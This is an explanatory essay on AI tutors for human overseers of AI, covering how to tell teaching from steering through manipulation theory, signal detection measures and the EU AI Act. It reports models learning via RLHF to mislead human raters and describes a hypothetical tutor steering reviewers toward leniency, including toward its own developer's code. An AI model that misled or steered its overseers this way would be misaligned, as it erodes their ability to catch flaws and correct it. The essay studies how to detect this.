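# Using AI tutors to raise human overseers' competence without steering their judgments

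## Why might the people who check AI need an AI to teach them?

AI developers rely on people to judge what their systems produce. Some of these people compare two answers to a question and mark the better one. Others test a new model before its release, or approve and refuse actions proposed by an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, such as changing files or sending payments. All of them are overseers, meaning people whose judgments of an AI system's output are used to train, approve, correct or stop it. As AI systems take on work that their overseers could not do themselves, the output becomes harder to judge well. An AI tutor might help by teaching overseers to judge better, but a system that can improve a person's judgment can also steer it.

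### What human verdicts are for

Human judgments enter training through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers collect people's ratings of a model's outputs, train a second model (the reward model) to predict those ratings, and adjust the first model so that its outputs score highly with the reward model. They use a reward model because asking a person to rate every output would cost too much. If raters cannot see a certain kind of flaw, the reward model learns to score flawed work as highly as sound work, and higher if the flawed work looks better.

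Missed flaws also do damage outside training. An evaluator who overlooks one reports the model as safer than it is, and a person supervising an agent lets the bad action through. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define human oversight as deliberate activity in which people monitor a system and intervene to reduce its risks. They argue that catching errors depends on whether the error is detectable, whether the overseer can detect it, and whether the available interventions work. A stop button addresses only the last of these conditions. *READY or Not* (2026) treats human supervision of deployed agents as a scarce resource with a budget. It counts over-reliance, which means following the AI on cases where it is wrong and the person alone would have done better, among the central failures of human review.

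Even people with relevant training often misjudge AI's work. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, asked ten students of computer science or electronic engineering to judge AI-written programs. The students had ten minutes for each program and could run the code and write their own tests. They misjudged 31.3% of the programs the model wrote before RLHF and 45.7% of those it wrote afterwards, and the training had barely made the programs more correct. The students tended to try two or three simple tests per program, and the training reward imitated this habit by rewarding any program that passed the two simplest tests.

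The rise between those two figures is in doubt. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the setup cut off the text of about a third of the programming problems and capped the length of the model's answers. The cap alone might have pushed the model towards dense programs that people struggle to read. The cuts were far worse in a separate question-answering task. When the three fixed that setup and used a newer model, RLHF raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, with no sign of the model gaming its reward. They did not repeat the human study or retrain on the programming task, and they accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead. The starting figure, from before the model was trained for approval, is more reliable. Students with the right background got nearly a third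 of their yes-or-no verdicts wrong.

### Scalable oversight

Scalable oversight is the name for methods that use AI to help people judge AI work they could not judge well alone. Sophie Bridgers of Google DeepMind, in the talk *Scalable Oversight*, describes the worry behind it as two crossing lines: at some point the models' ability to produce work overtakes people's ability to supervise it, and the aim is to make the supervision rise too. Three ideas recur in this research:

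- Critique: an AI points out flaws in a piece of AI output, and the person decides whether they are real.
- Debate: two AIs argue for opposing answers in front of a human judge, in the hope that the truth is easier to defend.
- Task decomposition: people and AIs split a large job into parts small enough for a person to check.

Whether such help works is still an open question. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, found no overall advantage for the simple protocols they tried. They also reanalyzed data from an earlier experiment in which people conversing with a model had outperformed both the model and unaided people. On factual questions, participants who talked with the model for more than one turn were less likely to answer correctly. Answering the questions they knew and otherwise going along with the model could explain part of the participants' success. They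 contributed things they already knew and the model did not, and that contribution shrinks as models improve.

If what the humans contributed was knowledge, then improving the overseer's knowledge deserves as much work as improving how the AI presents its arguments. Most scalable oversight research treats the overseer's competence as fixed and improves the help they get, while teaching aims to raise that competence.

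### Assistants and tutors

An AI assistant helps people with the judgment at hand, and its benefit appears while they are using it. Bridgers's team built a fact-checking assistant that searches for evidence and writes a report. The team compares how accurately people rate a model's answers with and without the report. That is a fair test of an assistant, but it doesn't measure what the raters could do a month later if the assistant were gone.

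An AI tutor is meant to make a person better at later judgments. Its success shows in an unassisted test, which the person takes afterward with no AI available. The same model can serve in either role, even in the same afternoon, which is one reason people confuse the two.

Overseers need some skill of their own even if an AI assistant will always be there to help. Their job is to catch an AI's mistakes, and the assistant is also an AI. When it errs, the person's own ability is the only check left. People with calculators have less need for mental arithmetic because calculators do not make the sort of mistakes that overseers are employed to catch. How much unaided skill an overseer needs depends on how often the assistant errs and how bad the consequences are.

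### One reviewer, three conversations

A reviewer at a software company might check AI-written code for security flaws before it goes live. *AI Code in the Wild* (2025) traced AI-written code through a thousand leading projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and through more than 7,000 code changes linked to catalogued vulnerabilities. It found that humans were acting as the security gatekeepers, and that where their review was shallow, defects introduced by AI lasted longer and spread to more files and projects.

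The reviewer also can't tell whether code is secure by whether it works. *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (2026) cites a benchmark in which roughly half of the AI-generated server programs that worked correctly were still open to attack. It also cites an experiment in which people who used an AI assistant on security-related programming tasks wrote less secure code and were more likely to believe it was secure. Both results depend on the models available at the time, but a reviewer's confidence is a poor guide to whether code is secure, whichever model is used.

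Suppose a reviewer is checking code that lets customers of a web shop download their invoices. The code checks that the customer has logged in, takes an invoice number from the web address, and returns the file. It never checks whose invoice it is, so anyone with an account can change the number and read a stranger's invoice. The code is tidy and passes its tests. The reviewer asks an AI whether to approve it.

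An assistant replies that the code is unsafe, points to the line that fetches the file, explains the security flaw and proposes a fix. Within a minute, the reviewer correctly rejects the code. Two weeks later, without an AI to help, the reviewer checks code that cancels medical appointments by number and has the same flaw. The reviewer may remember the explanation, but there is little reason to count on it, because nothing in the conversation required the reviewer to find anything.

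A tutor holds back its verdict and asks who can call this piece of code and which parts of the request the caller controls. The reviewer answers that any logged-in customer can call it and that the caller controls the invoice number. The tutor asks what happens if the customer types in someone else's number. The reviewer follows the number through the code, looks for a check and finds none. Only after that, the tutor explains that the code checks who the caller is but not what the caller may see. It then gives two more examples. One has the same flaw, planted on purpose so that the right verdict is certain. The other also appears to lack a check but is safe, because its database query returns only the caller's own records. Without that safe example, the reviewer could do well by rejecting everything with a number in it. The exchange takes perhaps fifteen minutes, and a reviewer with forty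 changes waiting will be tempted to ask for the answer instead.

Steering can look very much like the tutor's lesson. The AI opens with the same question about who can call the code. It then tells the reviewer that the login check decides such cases, that the surrounding software usually handles ownership, and that experienced reviewers do not delay a release over it. The reviewer comes away with a rule, some vocabulary and more confidence, then approves the invoice code and the next twenty pieces like it.

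Steering means changing an overseer's verdicts in a chosen or systematic direction without improving their ability to tell good output from bad. The direction can be towards rejection as well as approval. Suppose that a competitor's model wrote the invoice code, and that the AI had taught the reviewer to distrust anything from that competitor. The reviewer would correctly reject this code, but would also reject the competitor's sound code. A well-taught reviewer would reject the invoice code too, so telling the two reviewers apart takes many items and measures designed for the purpose. Steering doesn't require a motive, since a tutor that was mistaken about what the surrounding software does would give the same bad lesson.

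### Where the lessons come from

An AI that knows enough about security to teach the reviewer may well be the model that wrote the code. If not, it may be an earlier version of that model or a rival trained on much the same material. Recchia and colleagues describe a "dependency trap" in oversight generally: people want AI to extend their abilities where expert judgment is unreliable or scarce, but they need human judgment to be confident in the AI's work there. With tutoring, the dependence begins earlier, because the reviewer's opinion of the model rests partly on what that model, or a closely related one, taught the reviewer to look for.

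*Broken by Default* (2026) tested whether models could find security flaws in their own code. The researchers collected AI-written programs that a mathematical solver had proved vulnerable, then asked the model that had written each one to review it for security. The models flagged 70 of the 89 programs, or 78.7%. This is encouraging for tutoring, because a model that can often identify flaws it failed to avoid while writing can teach reviewers about them. But the models missed the other 19 programs, and a lesson based on their verdicts would present those programs to the reviewer as examples of safe code. The experiment also provides little evidence about false alarms, since every program was vulnerable and a model that flagged everything would have scored 100%.

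Using a different model as the tutor should help, though it is unclear how much. *AI Code in the Wild* found near-identical insecure templates in unrelated projects and attributes them to shared models. Two models with overlapping training could also share such flaws, and then neither would correct the other. Where human experts exist and have the time, they can write some of the lessons.

The solver was the strongest protection in the *Broken by Default* experiment because its proofs established which programs were vulnerable without relying on any of the models. The proofs could therefore serve as an answer key independent of the tutor. Much AI work outside code has no such solver, and where the AI also knows more than every available expert, there are theoretical limits to what teaching can achieve.

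### Legal duties on overseers' competence

Lawmakers have approached the same problem through rules about staff. Three provisions of the European Union's AI Act of 2024 relate to what overseers must know. In July 2026 the EU softened one and postponed the other two.

Article 4 of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 concerns AI literacy in general. It applies to providers, firms that develop AI systems or put them on the market under their own name, and to deployers, organisations that use them. The original article required both to take measures to ensure, as best they could, "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, replaced this with a duty to take measures "to support the development of AI literacy", and added that nobody has to guarantee any specific level in any individual. According to its preamble,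 a strict duty did not suit every kind of firm and weighed most on small ones.

The other two provisions apply only to high-risk systems. *Article 14*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires providers to build these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, stop the system, and "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output automatically or too much. *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

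The July amendment postponed these oversight duties without changing their wording. For systems in the sensitive areas listed in Annex III of the Act, which include education, asylum and criminal proceedings, the duties now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). For AI in products already covered by EU safety legislation, they start on 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market by then are generally exempt unless their makers change them significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

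The code reviewer's employer therefore has a light duty under Article 4 today. Articles 14 and 26 would apply to the reviewer only if the system under review counted as high-risk, and an ordinary coding tool probably does not. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) cites a Commission estimate that 5–15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk.

Even where the duties apply in full, they are vague about skill. Article 26 requires "necessary" competence but sets no test for it. Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will reduce the awareness duty to posting a notice. They also point out that the duty falls on providers, while deployers are responsible for several causes of automation bias, such as workload and training. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) argues that a mandate alone does not make oversight effective, because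 overseers who lack knowledge of the system or influence over it may end up rubber-stamping its decisions. Enforcement is also hard. Laux and Ruschemeier note that proving an overseer deferred too much requires identifying the verdict an unbiased overseer would have reached, which is difficult or impossible for many oversight decisions.

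## What separates a taught overseer from a steered one?

A good lesson changes a reviewer's verdicts, so changed verdicts alone are not evidence of steering. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, make a similar point against researchers who would classify all intentional influence as manipulative. A program that puts mathematics exercises in the best order for a student works by changing what the student believes, and the student may even have asked for it.

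So steering must differ from teaching in how the change comes about or in what the reviewer can do afterwards. Philosophers and psychologists have distinguished the two in several ways, which we can test on the code reviewer's two lessons. The tutor had the reviewer trace the invoice request until the missing check turned up, whereas the steering AI taught that a login check is enough in such cases.

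### Persuasion and manipulation

Philosophers usually contrast manipulation with rational persuasion, which works by offering reasons, and with coercion, which works by force or threats. Beyond that they disagree, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) sorts most accounts by whether they treat manipulation as bypassing reasoning, as trickery, or as pressure.

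An influential account of the bypassing kind, by Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, defines manipulation as influence that people are not aware of and could not easily become aware of. The reviewer's bad lesson does not fit this definition well, because the AI stated its rule about logins openly, gave a reason and left the reviewer free to disagree. Something was hidden only if the AI or the firm behind it had a concealed purpose, such as getting its own code approved. The good tutor did hide things. It withheld its verdict and did not reveal at the start which of its two practice examples contained the planted flaw, because reviewers would learn little otherwise. The tutor can be defended on the grounds that the reviewer knows it works this way and gets the answers at the end.

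Trickery fits the bad lesson better. In Robert Noggle's version, manipulators try to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that apply to them. Beliefs should be true, for instance, and attention should go to what matters for the choice. The bad lesson left the reviewer with a false belief about logins, attention on the wrong line of code and too much confidence in the rule. An AI can do this without saying anything false. Carroll and colleagues give the example of keeping someone off a plane by telling them about real, recent crashes. A tutor could likewise show the reviewer thirty missing checks that all turned out to be harmless.

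Some supporters of the trickery view judge whether a belief is faulty by the manipulator's own opinion, and others judge it by the facts. An AI that had simply learned the wrong rule about logins would be manipulating people only by the factual standard. That standard matters more for oversight, because the customers' invoices are equally exposed whether or not the AI knows the rule is wrong.

The bad lesson also contained some pressure, because the remark that experienced reviewers do not delay a release over such things makes disagreement embarrassing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists another everyday tactic, making someone doubt their own judgment so that they will rely on the manipulator's advice. A tutor that did this would create dependence, meaning that the person would perform well with the AI but worse without it than if they had never used it.

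Michael Klenk's account, described in the same entry, doesn't require any plan to deceive. For Klenk, manipulators influence people without caring whether their method reveals reasons to do, think or feel as the manipulator wishes. A firm would fit this description if it adjusted its tutor until reviewers enjoyed the lessons and finished them quickly, but never checked whether the explanations were right. Klenk's account assumes an influencer with a certain frame of mind, and it isn't obvious that an AI has one. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests imputing intention to an AI from its designers' aims, the product's purpose, the user's intention, or effects that somebody should have foreseen, as in negligence law. Foreseeable effects suit the case of tutoring, because a firm that never tests its lessons can easily foresee that some of them will be wrong.

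### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

Carroll and colleagues take a more technical approach. They characterise manipulation by AI systems along four axes and discuss how one might measure each.

An AI system has an incentive to influence people in a particular way when doing so would raise its reward in training. If a developer rewarded a tutor for the number of outputs its pupils later approved, the tutor would have an incentive to make them lenient. A tutor rewarded for its pupils' scores on an unassisted test also has an incentive to change what they believe, but that influence is desirable. An incentive doesn't guarantee the behaviour, and a system without one can still do harm by accident. Identifying incentives is useful mainly to designers, because they can change them.

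Carroll and colleagues define a system as having intent if people can understand it as planning how its behaviour will affect some objective, which implies nothing about an inner life. Researchers have not agreed on how to measure intent, but one promising approach is to change the circumstances and see whether the system adapts in a way that preserves its influence. Suppose the reviewer learns from a colleague that logins do not settle who owns an invoice. An AI that had merely absorbed a bad rule would probably repeat the rule or give it up. If the AI instead produced a new argument for approving the same code, and another when that one failed, the case for intent would be much stronger.

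Covertness is hard to measure with the obvious method, asking people whether they noticed the influence, because they may misunderstand the system and the question itself may prompt them to say yes. Measuring harm requires a comparison with how the person would have turned out otherwise. That is difficult for the social media recommenders that Carroll and colleagues discuss, because it is unclear what having no recommender would look like. It is easier for a tutor, because an evaluator can find similar reviewers who never had the lesson.

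According to the Stanford entry, Anne Barnhill argues that for many practical purposes, rather than define manipulation, it is better to identify the feature of an influence that worries people and ask whether it is a problem. In oversight, it is fairly clear that the worrying feature is changing overseers' verdicts without improving their ability to tell good output from bad. That defeats the purpose of oversight whether or not anyone hid or intended anything, so the last section's definition of steering leaves out both secrecy and motive.

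### Education and indoctrination

Philosophers of education have long argued about where teaching ends and indoctrination begins. Some distinguish the two by the teacher's methods, some by the subject matter and some by the teacher's aims. Others look at the result, and say that indoctrinated people hold a belief, possibly a true one, in such a way that they no longer respond to evidence against it.

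Suppose the tutor had drilled the code reviewer to reject any code without a visible ownership check. The reviewer would correctly reject the invoice code. The rule is a good one, but the reviewer doesn't know what it is for, so they would also reject another program with no visible check, even after a colleague pointed out that it is safe because its database query returns only the caller's own records.

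A tutor's methods are a poor guide to whether it is teaching or steering, because every beginner has to take a good deal on trust until they have the background to follow the justifications. But that trust should be temporary. A taught overseer can eventually explain why a rule holds and where it stops applying, and can catch the tutor when it gets the rule wrong. An evaluator can test for this by presenting good evidence against something the tutor taught and seeing whether the overseer changes their mind.

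### Boosts and nudges

Behavioural scientists who study public policy draw a similar distinction between nudges and boosts. *Nudging and Boosting* (Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff, 2017) takes its definition of a nudge from Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein: a change in how a choice is presented that alters people's behaviour predictably, without forbidding any option or significantly changing financial incentives. Enrolling employees in a pension plan unless they opt out is a standard example, and it works because many people do nothing. A boost improves people's competence to make their own choices. In code review, a tool that preselects "reject" for every change to the payment system is a nudge. It may be sensible, but the reviewer learns nothing about payments from it.

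Some boosts help only with the problem at hand. For example, people often misjudge what a positive medical test means when they get the information as probabilities, and they do better with counts, such as "10 of 1,000 people have the disease". Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer used a computer tutorial to teach people to convert probabilities to counts themselves, and Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff report that the skill had not declined after 15 weeks. An AI tutor would teach overseers to make this conversion rather than make it for them, as an AI assistant would.

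Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff distinguish a nudge from a boost by removing the intervention. If people return to their old behaviour, it was probably a nudge. If the new behaviour lasts, it was more likely a boost. They concede that a nudge can leave a lasting habit when people meet it often enough, and say that it has then become a boost. Counting such habits as boosts may be harmless for pensions, but it is too loose a standard for oversight. A reviewer who learned that a login check settles everything will go on approving bad code long after the lesson, yet the test would count that lesson as a boost. Lasting behaviour shows that the reviewer learned something, which could as easily be a mistake as a skill.

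They also argue that boosts need the learner's active cooperation, so their aims must be in the open and people can decline them. This would rule out a tutor with a secret purpose. They admit that this protection is weaker for boosts in a compulsory school curriculum, and the same applies at work, where staff may have to complete the course. A tutor can also be entirely open about its aims and still teach the wrong rule about logins.

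### Facts, skills and standards

When a tutor teaches a fact, such as whether a database query returns only the caller's own records, or a skill, such as following an invoice number through the code, somebody can establish the right verdict without the tutor, as the mathematical solver did in *Broken by Default*. Standards of what counts as good are different, because any answer key contains somebody's values. An overseer who rates a chatbot's answers may have to choose between a blunt answer and a kind but vaguer one, or decide whether an answer about abortion is fair to both sides. If the people who wrote the key prefer kind answers, a tutor can raise overseers' scores by teaching them to prefer kind answers too, and it is hard to say whether the overseers have learned anything or just adopted the key writers' preference.

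*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) considers how people detect inaccurate and unfair outputs. An evaluator can confirm many inaccuracies, such as a wrong classification, by checking a record of the true answer. But people with different views of fairness will disagree about which outputs are unfair, even before any overseer is tested.

Carroll and colleagues meet the same difficulty in defining harmful influence. One proposal is to compare how a system's users change with how they would have changed without it. But without the system they might have become more left-wing or more polarised, and treating that as the neutral baseline is a political choice. As a partial remedy, they suggest asking people in advance how they want a system to influence them, and afterwards whether they approve of the change. They accept that this still involves value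 judgments. The second question is especially weak when a tutor teaches standards, because a reviewer who has adopted the tutor's standards will tend to approve of having adopted them.

It helps if a tutor attributes each standard to whoever set it. For example, a tutor can teach as fact that the employer's policy forbids releasing code that exposes any customer's records, and it can train reviewers to apply that policy. An answer key can then be right or wrong about what the policy requires, but it can't show that the policy is good. A tutor that moves from "the policy forbids this" to "this is bad" goes beyond the key.

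### Measuring skill and leniency separately

For facts and skills, where an independent answer key is possible, researchers can use signal detection theory to tell a taught overseer from a steered one. This standard method in psychology separates how well people can tell two things apart from how readily they say yes. Langer and colleagues apply it to human oversight. Gaube and colleagues describe monitoring AI systems as a signal detection task and give lack of training as one reason people miss signs of trouble.

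The calculation starts from two rates. The hit rate, H, is the share of flawed outputs that the overseer calls flawed. The false alarm rate, F, is the share of sound outputs that the overseer calls flawed.

The theory assumes that each output leaves the overseer with an impression of how suspicious it is. Flawed outputs seem more suspicious on average, but impressions vary, so the two kinds form overlapping bell curves. The overseer calls an output flawed whenever its suspiciousness passes some cut-off. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the distance of the cut-off from the point halfway between the peaks. If the curves are equally wide, both follow from the two rates:

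d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

Here z converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. A d′ of 0 means the overseer cannot tell flawed output from sound output at all. An overseer with a higher c is more lenient and wants more evidence before calling an output flawed.

In a hypothetical example, an overseer reviews 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are flawed. Before tutoring, the overseer catches 60% of the flaws and raises false alarms on 30% of the sound outputs. Since z(60%) is 0.253 and z(30%) is −0.524, d′ is 0.78 and c is 0.14. The table compares this overseer with two possible results of tutoring.

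| | Before tutoring | Taught | Steered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flaws caught, of 100 | 60 | 80 | 42 |
| False alarms, of 900 sound outputs | 270 (30%) | 180 (20%) | 144 (16%) |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 0.78 | 1.68 | 0.79 |
| Criterion, c | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.60 |
| Correct verdicts, of 1,000 | 690 | 800 | 798 |

The taught overseer lets 20 flaws through and the steered overseer lets through 58, which is more than before the lessons. A manager who looked only at correct verdicts would miss this difference, because the two overseers' totals are about the same. The steered overseer's sensitivity has hardly changed. Their score rose because they became more lenient, and nine outputs in ten were sound. Someone who approved all 1,000 without reading them would get 900 right, more than either overseer. If half of the outputs had been flawed, the same hit and false alarm rates would have given 650 correct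 verdicts before tutoring, 800 for the taught overseer and 630 for the steered one.

Researchers evaluating real training have confused leniency with skill. Bad News is an online game in which players learn the techniques of misinformation by using them. In its first evaluation, players rated fake headlines as less reliable after the game than before, and the researchers took this as preliminary evidence that the game protected people. *Re-examining the bad news game* (Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2025) recounts a later re-analysis of the available experiments that separated leniency from skill. It found that, in all but two cases, players had become more suspicious of news in general and no better at telling true from false.

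The two exceptions also had weaknesses. In one, the true headlines were so well known that players already rated them near the top of the scale before the game. In the other, all 1,002 participants, who were in India, saw one set of headlines before the game and another after it, so the second set may simply have been easier. Seabrooke and colleagues ran a similar experiment with 150 Indian participants and swapped the two sets for about half of them. Overall, neither discrimination nor leniency changed. Their result is not conclusive, because each test had only two true and six fake headlines and there was no comparison group that skipped the game. People evaluating an AI tutor could make any of these mistakes.

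Short tests are a particular problem for d′. With 20 flawed and 20 sound items, the measured d′ of the untutored overseer in the table would have a standard error of about 0.4, half the value of d′ itself. Leniency seems easier to measure reliably. In *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?*, Hubeny, Nahon and colleagues (2025) asked 274 Americans to judge 80 political headlines. The internal consistency of their leniency scores was 0.91, where 1 is perfect, compared with only 0.68 for their sensitivity scores. People running a tutoring programme may therefore detect that reviewers have become more lenient well before they can tell whether those reviewers have become more skilled.

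d′ can't be computed directly for overseers who never raise an alarm, because z has no finite value at 0% or 100%. Hubeny and colleagues replaced a rate of 0 with 1/(2N), where N is the number of items of that kind. This does no harm when both kinds are equally numerous, as theirs were. But with 100 flawed and 900 sound outputs, it would give someone who approved everything unread a d′ of about 0.7.

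### Unassisted, delayed and transfer tests

A high d′ is weak evidence that an overseer has learned if the AI is still helping. An unassisted test removes any gain that came from the tutor's hints during the task. A test some weeks later detects gains that depended on fresh memory of the lesson.

A transfer test uses new kinds of problem to detect rules that are too narrow. A reviewer who learned from the invoice lesson to "distrust numbers in web addresses" will catch the code that cancels medical appointments by number. The same reviewer may miss a program that takes the customer's identity from a hidden field in a form, or one that lets ordinary staff use an administrator's function. Neither program has a number in the address, but both share the underlying fault of never checking what the caller is allowed to do.

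### Tutor-wrong items

A reviewer who has learned to judge and one who has learned to think like the tutor will give the same verdict on most test items, because a decent tutor is usually right. Evaluators can tell the two apart using tutor-wrong items, which are items the tutor is known to judge incorrectly. To find them, evaluators can run the tutor on problems with an independent answer key and keep the ones it gets wrong. The 19 vulnerable programs that the models in *Broken by Default* failed to flag are an example.

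Problems that fool the tutor are often hard for people too, so a low score on them doesn't by itself show that the tutor steered a reviewer. A better test compares tutored reviewers with similar reviewers who never had the tutor. If the tutored reviewers do worse, and their errors tend to match the tutor's, they have picked up its mistakes.

The closest precedent, *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023), tested an AI assistant. Participants diagnosed an invented disease from pictures of tissue with cells in two colours, and the diagnosis depended only on which colour was more common. They first practised until they could do this reliably. In the first experiment, 169 students then judged 60 pictures, and about half of the students received advice from a simulated AI. The advice was right for 50 pictures and wrong for the ten that had one particular mixture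 of colours. On those ten, students with the advice made 2.21 errors on average, against 0.69 for students without it.

The second experiment, with 199 participants, added 25 pictures that everyone judged without the AI. Those who had worked with the AI kept making its errors. They had learned the correct rule before the AI appeared, so the errors did not come from a lack of knowledge.

A follow-up, *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), found that a warning reduced this carry-over. Telling people how often the AI was wrong worked better than giving the equivalent figure for how often it was right. Even so, people who had the AI's support made more errors than people who had worked without it. Neither study shows what a tutor would do. The simulated AI in the first study gave verdicts without reasons, while a tutor gives reasons,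 which could make its mistakes easier to notice or more convincing.

Evaluators also need to measure people's judgments before the lesson, because those judgments drift even without AI. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether groups of faces looked more sad or more happy. They began with a small bias, which faded over 150 trials without AI. They then saw answers from a biased AI, and switched their own answer on about 33% of trials when the AI disagreed, compared with 0.3% when it agreed. Without the earlier trials, the researchers could not have separated participants' initial bias from the bias the AI caused.

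### Leniency towards one topic or one developer

A tutor can make an overseer more lenient on some material and stricter on other material without changing their average leniency. Hubeny and colleagues measured a similar unevenness. They calculated c separately for headlines that suited a participant's party and headlines that suited the other party, and used the difference as a measure of "myside bias". (They count a true headline judged true as a hit, so in their paper a higher c means a more sceptical judge.) The difference averaged 0.66, which is larger than the gap in c between the untutored and the steered overseer in the table.

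The same calculation works for an overseer who reviews code from two developers. Suppose one of them supplies the tutor, and the lessons make the reviewer lenient towards that developer's code and harsh towards the rival's. The reviewer catches 42% of flaws in the supplier's code with 16% false alarms, so c is 0.60. For the rival's code the figures are 76% and 47%, which give almost the same sensitivity but a c of −0.32. If each developer contributes equal numbers of flawed and sound outputs, the combined rates are 59% and 31.5%. The combined c is then 0.13, compared with 0.14 before the tutoring, and combined sensitivity falls only from 0.78 to 0.71. An evaluator who never split the results by developer would probably see nothing wrong.

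A single average can also hide where a lesson worked. *Softly empowering a prosocial expert in the family* reports a trial of an intervention against political misinformation, which improved people's ability to tell real from fake news after four weeks. The improvement on pro-government news was about twice that on pro-opposition news, and only the pro-government result was statistically significant. This is a reason to look at topics separately, though it doesn't establish a real difference between the two. The trial also used differences in average ratings, which Seabrooke and colleagues criticise for mixing skill with leniency. Evaluators should decide in advance how to split the results, because anyone who tries enough splits will find a striking difference by chance.

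A split criterion may have an innocent explanation, since a reviewer has good reason to be stricter with a rival's models if they really do write worse code. Hubeny and colleagues similarly suggest that partisans may be protecting cherished beliefs or may just be relying on strong prior ones. Showing reviewers the same code under different developers' names would help, because any difference in their verdicts must then come from the name.

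### What the measures miss

Greater leniency can be a correction. Compared with the overseer before tutoring, the steered overseer in the table missed 18 more flaws and raised 126 fewer false alarms. If a missed flaw does less harm than seven false alarms, the employer is better off. An overseer should become more lenient if they used to reject far too much, or if the AI systems they review now make fewer mistakes. The figures show only that the criterion moved, and the people accountable for the harm from both kinds of error should decide whether it should have. They can openly tell reviewers to be more lenient and explain why, whereas a tutor that causes the same shift sets the employer's policy without being asked to.

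d′ also doesn't measure how serious a flaw is. A reviewer who learns to catch many small faults but starts to miss the occasional disastrous one can end up with a better score. A tutor might also teach well on everything except one kind of flaw. Its reviewers' overall sensitivity would rise, but they would all still approve work with that kind of flaw every time. Evaluators can guard against this only by splitting the results by type of flaw as well as by developer, which requires many more items.

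The measures don't show how the tutor got its results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a teacher who manipulates a student into taking a class that later improves the student's capacity for critical reflection. If a tutor did something similar to an overseer, the overseer's d′ would rise, but the overseer might still have grounds for complaint.

All these calculations need an answer key. If the key consists of the tutor's verdicts, a rising d′ shows only that overseers agree with the tutor more often. A key written by experts who had the same lessons is hardly better. Planted flaws, proofs and later outcomes can provide an independent key for some kinds of work. Where no expert can judge an output and no tool can check it, nobody can count hits and false alarms.

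## Do AI tutors teach people to work without them?

An overseer who has learned from a tutor should do better on an unassisted test than similar people who never had the tutor. Researchers have run this kind of test mostly on schoolchildren and university students. On average, students who use AI learn a little more than students who don't, but some trials found large gains and one found a substantial loss.

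Researchers usually report these effects in standard deviations, which lets them compare tests with different scales. A gain of 0.3 standard deviations would move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 62nd.

### Tutoring before chatbots

In 1984 the educational psychologist Benjamin Bloom reported that pupils with a personal tutor scored about two standard deviations higher than pupils in an ordinary class, and asked how schools could afford to get the same result. Later reviews found smaller effects. In 2011 Kurt VanLehn put the gain at 0.79 standard deviations for human tutoring and 0.76 for computer tutors that responded to each step of a pupil's work. In 2016 James Kulik and J. D. Fletcher reviewed 50 evaluations of computer tutors and found a median gain of 0.66, though the gains were much smaller on standardised tests than on tests written to match the program. Experts had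 to write the lessons, hints and feedback rules for these systems by hand. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) points out that a developer can now build a conversational tutor from a single prompt.

### The average effect of generative AI

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, collected 14 randomised experiments. Each compared students who had generative AI with students who had none, then tested both groups without it. The average gain from having AI was 0.19 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.29). Some experiments used ordinary chatbots and others used purpose-built tutors, and several lasted only one session.

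*The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), a Stanford review from AI Hub for Education, counted 52 papers with strong causal evidence in November, up from 20 in March. But most research on AI tutors still doesn't show whether anyone learned. Of the 88 papers that Adak and colleagues examined, 77 assessed how good the teaching looked, and only 34 measured any later result for the learner or the task.

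### Trials against human teachers

In 2025, Gregory Kestin and colleagues at Harvard published one of the best-known trials. The 194 students in a physics course studied one topic with an AI tutor and another in class, a week apart, and learned more with the tutor in less time. The class was a demanding comparison because students worked through problems together and got feedback from the lecturer. According to the education news site MindShift, Kestin told the tutor to reveal only one step at a time and to encourage students to try a problem before seeing the answer. Each student had only one lesson of each kind, so the trial provides little evidence about the effects of a longer course.

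*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, 2025) tested LearnLM, a Google model with extra training for teaching, as a tutor on Eedi, a mathematics website that hundreds of British schools use. The trial involved 165 pupils aged 13 to 15. When a pupil got the first question of a unit wrong, the site randomly offered a pre-written hint about that mistake, a chat with a human tutor, or a chat with LearnLM. A human tutor checked every message LearnLM drafted and could rewrite it before the pupil saw it.

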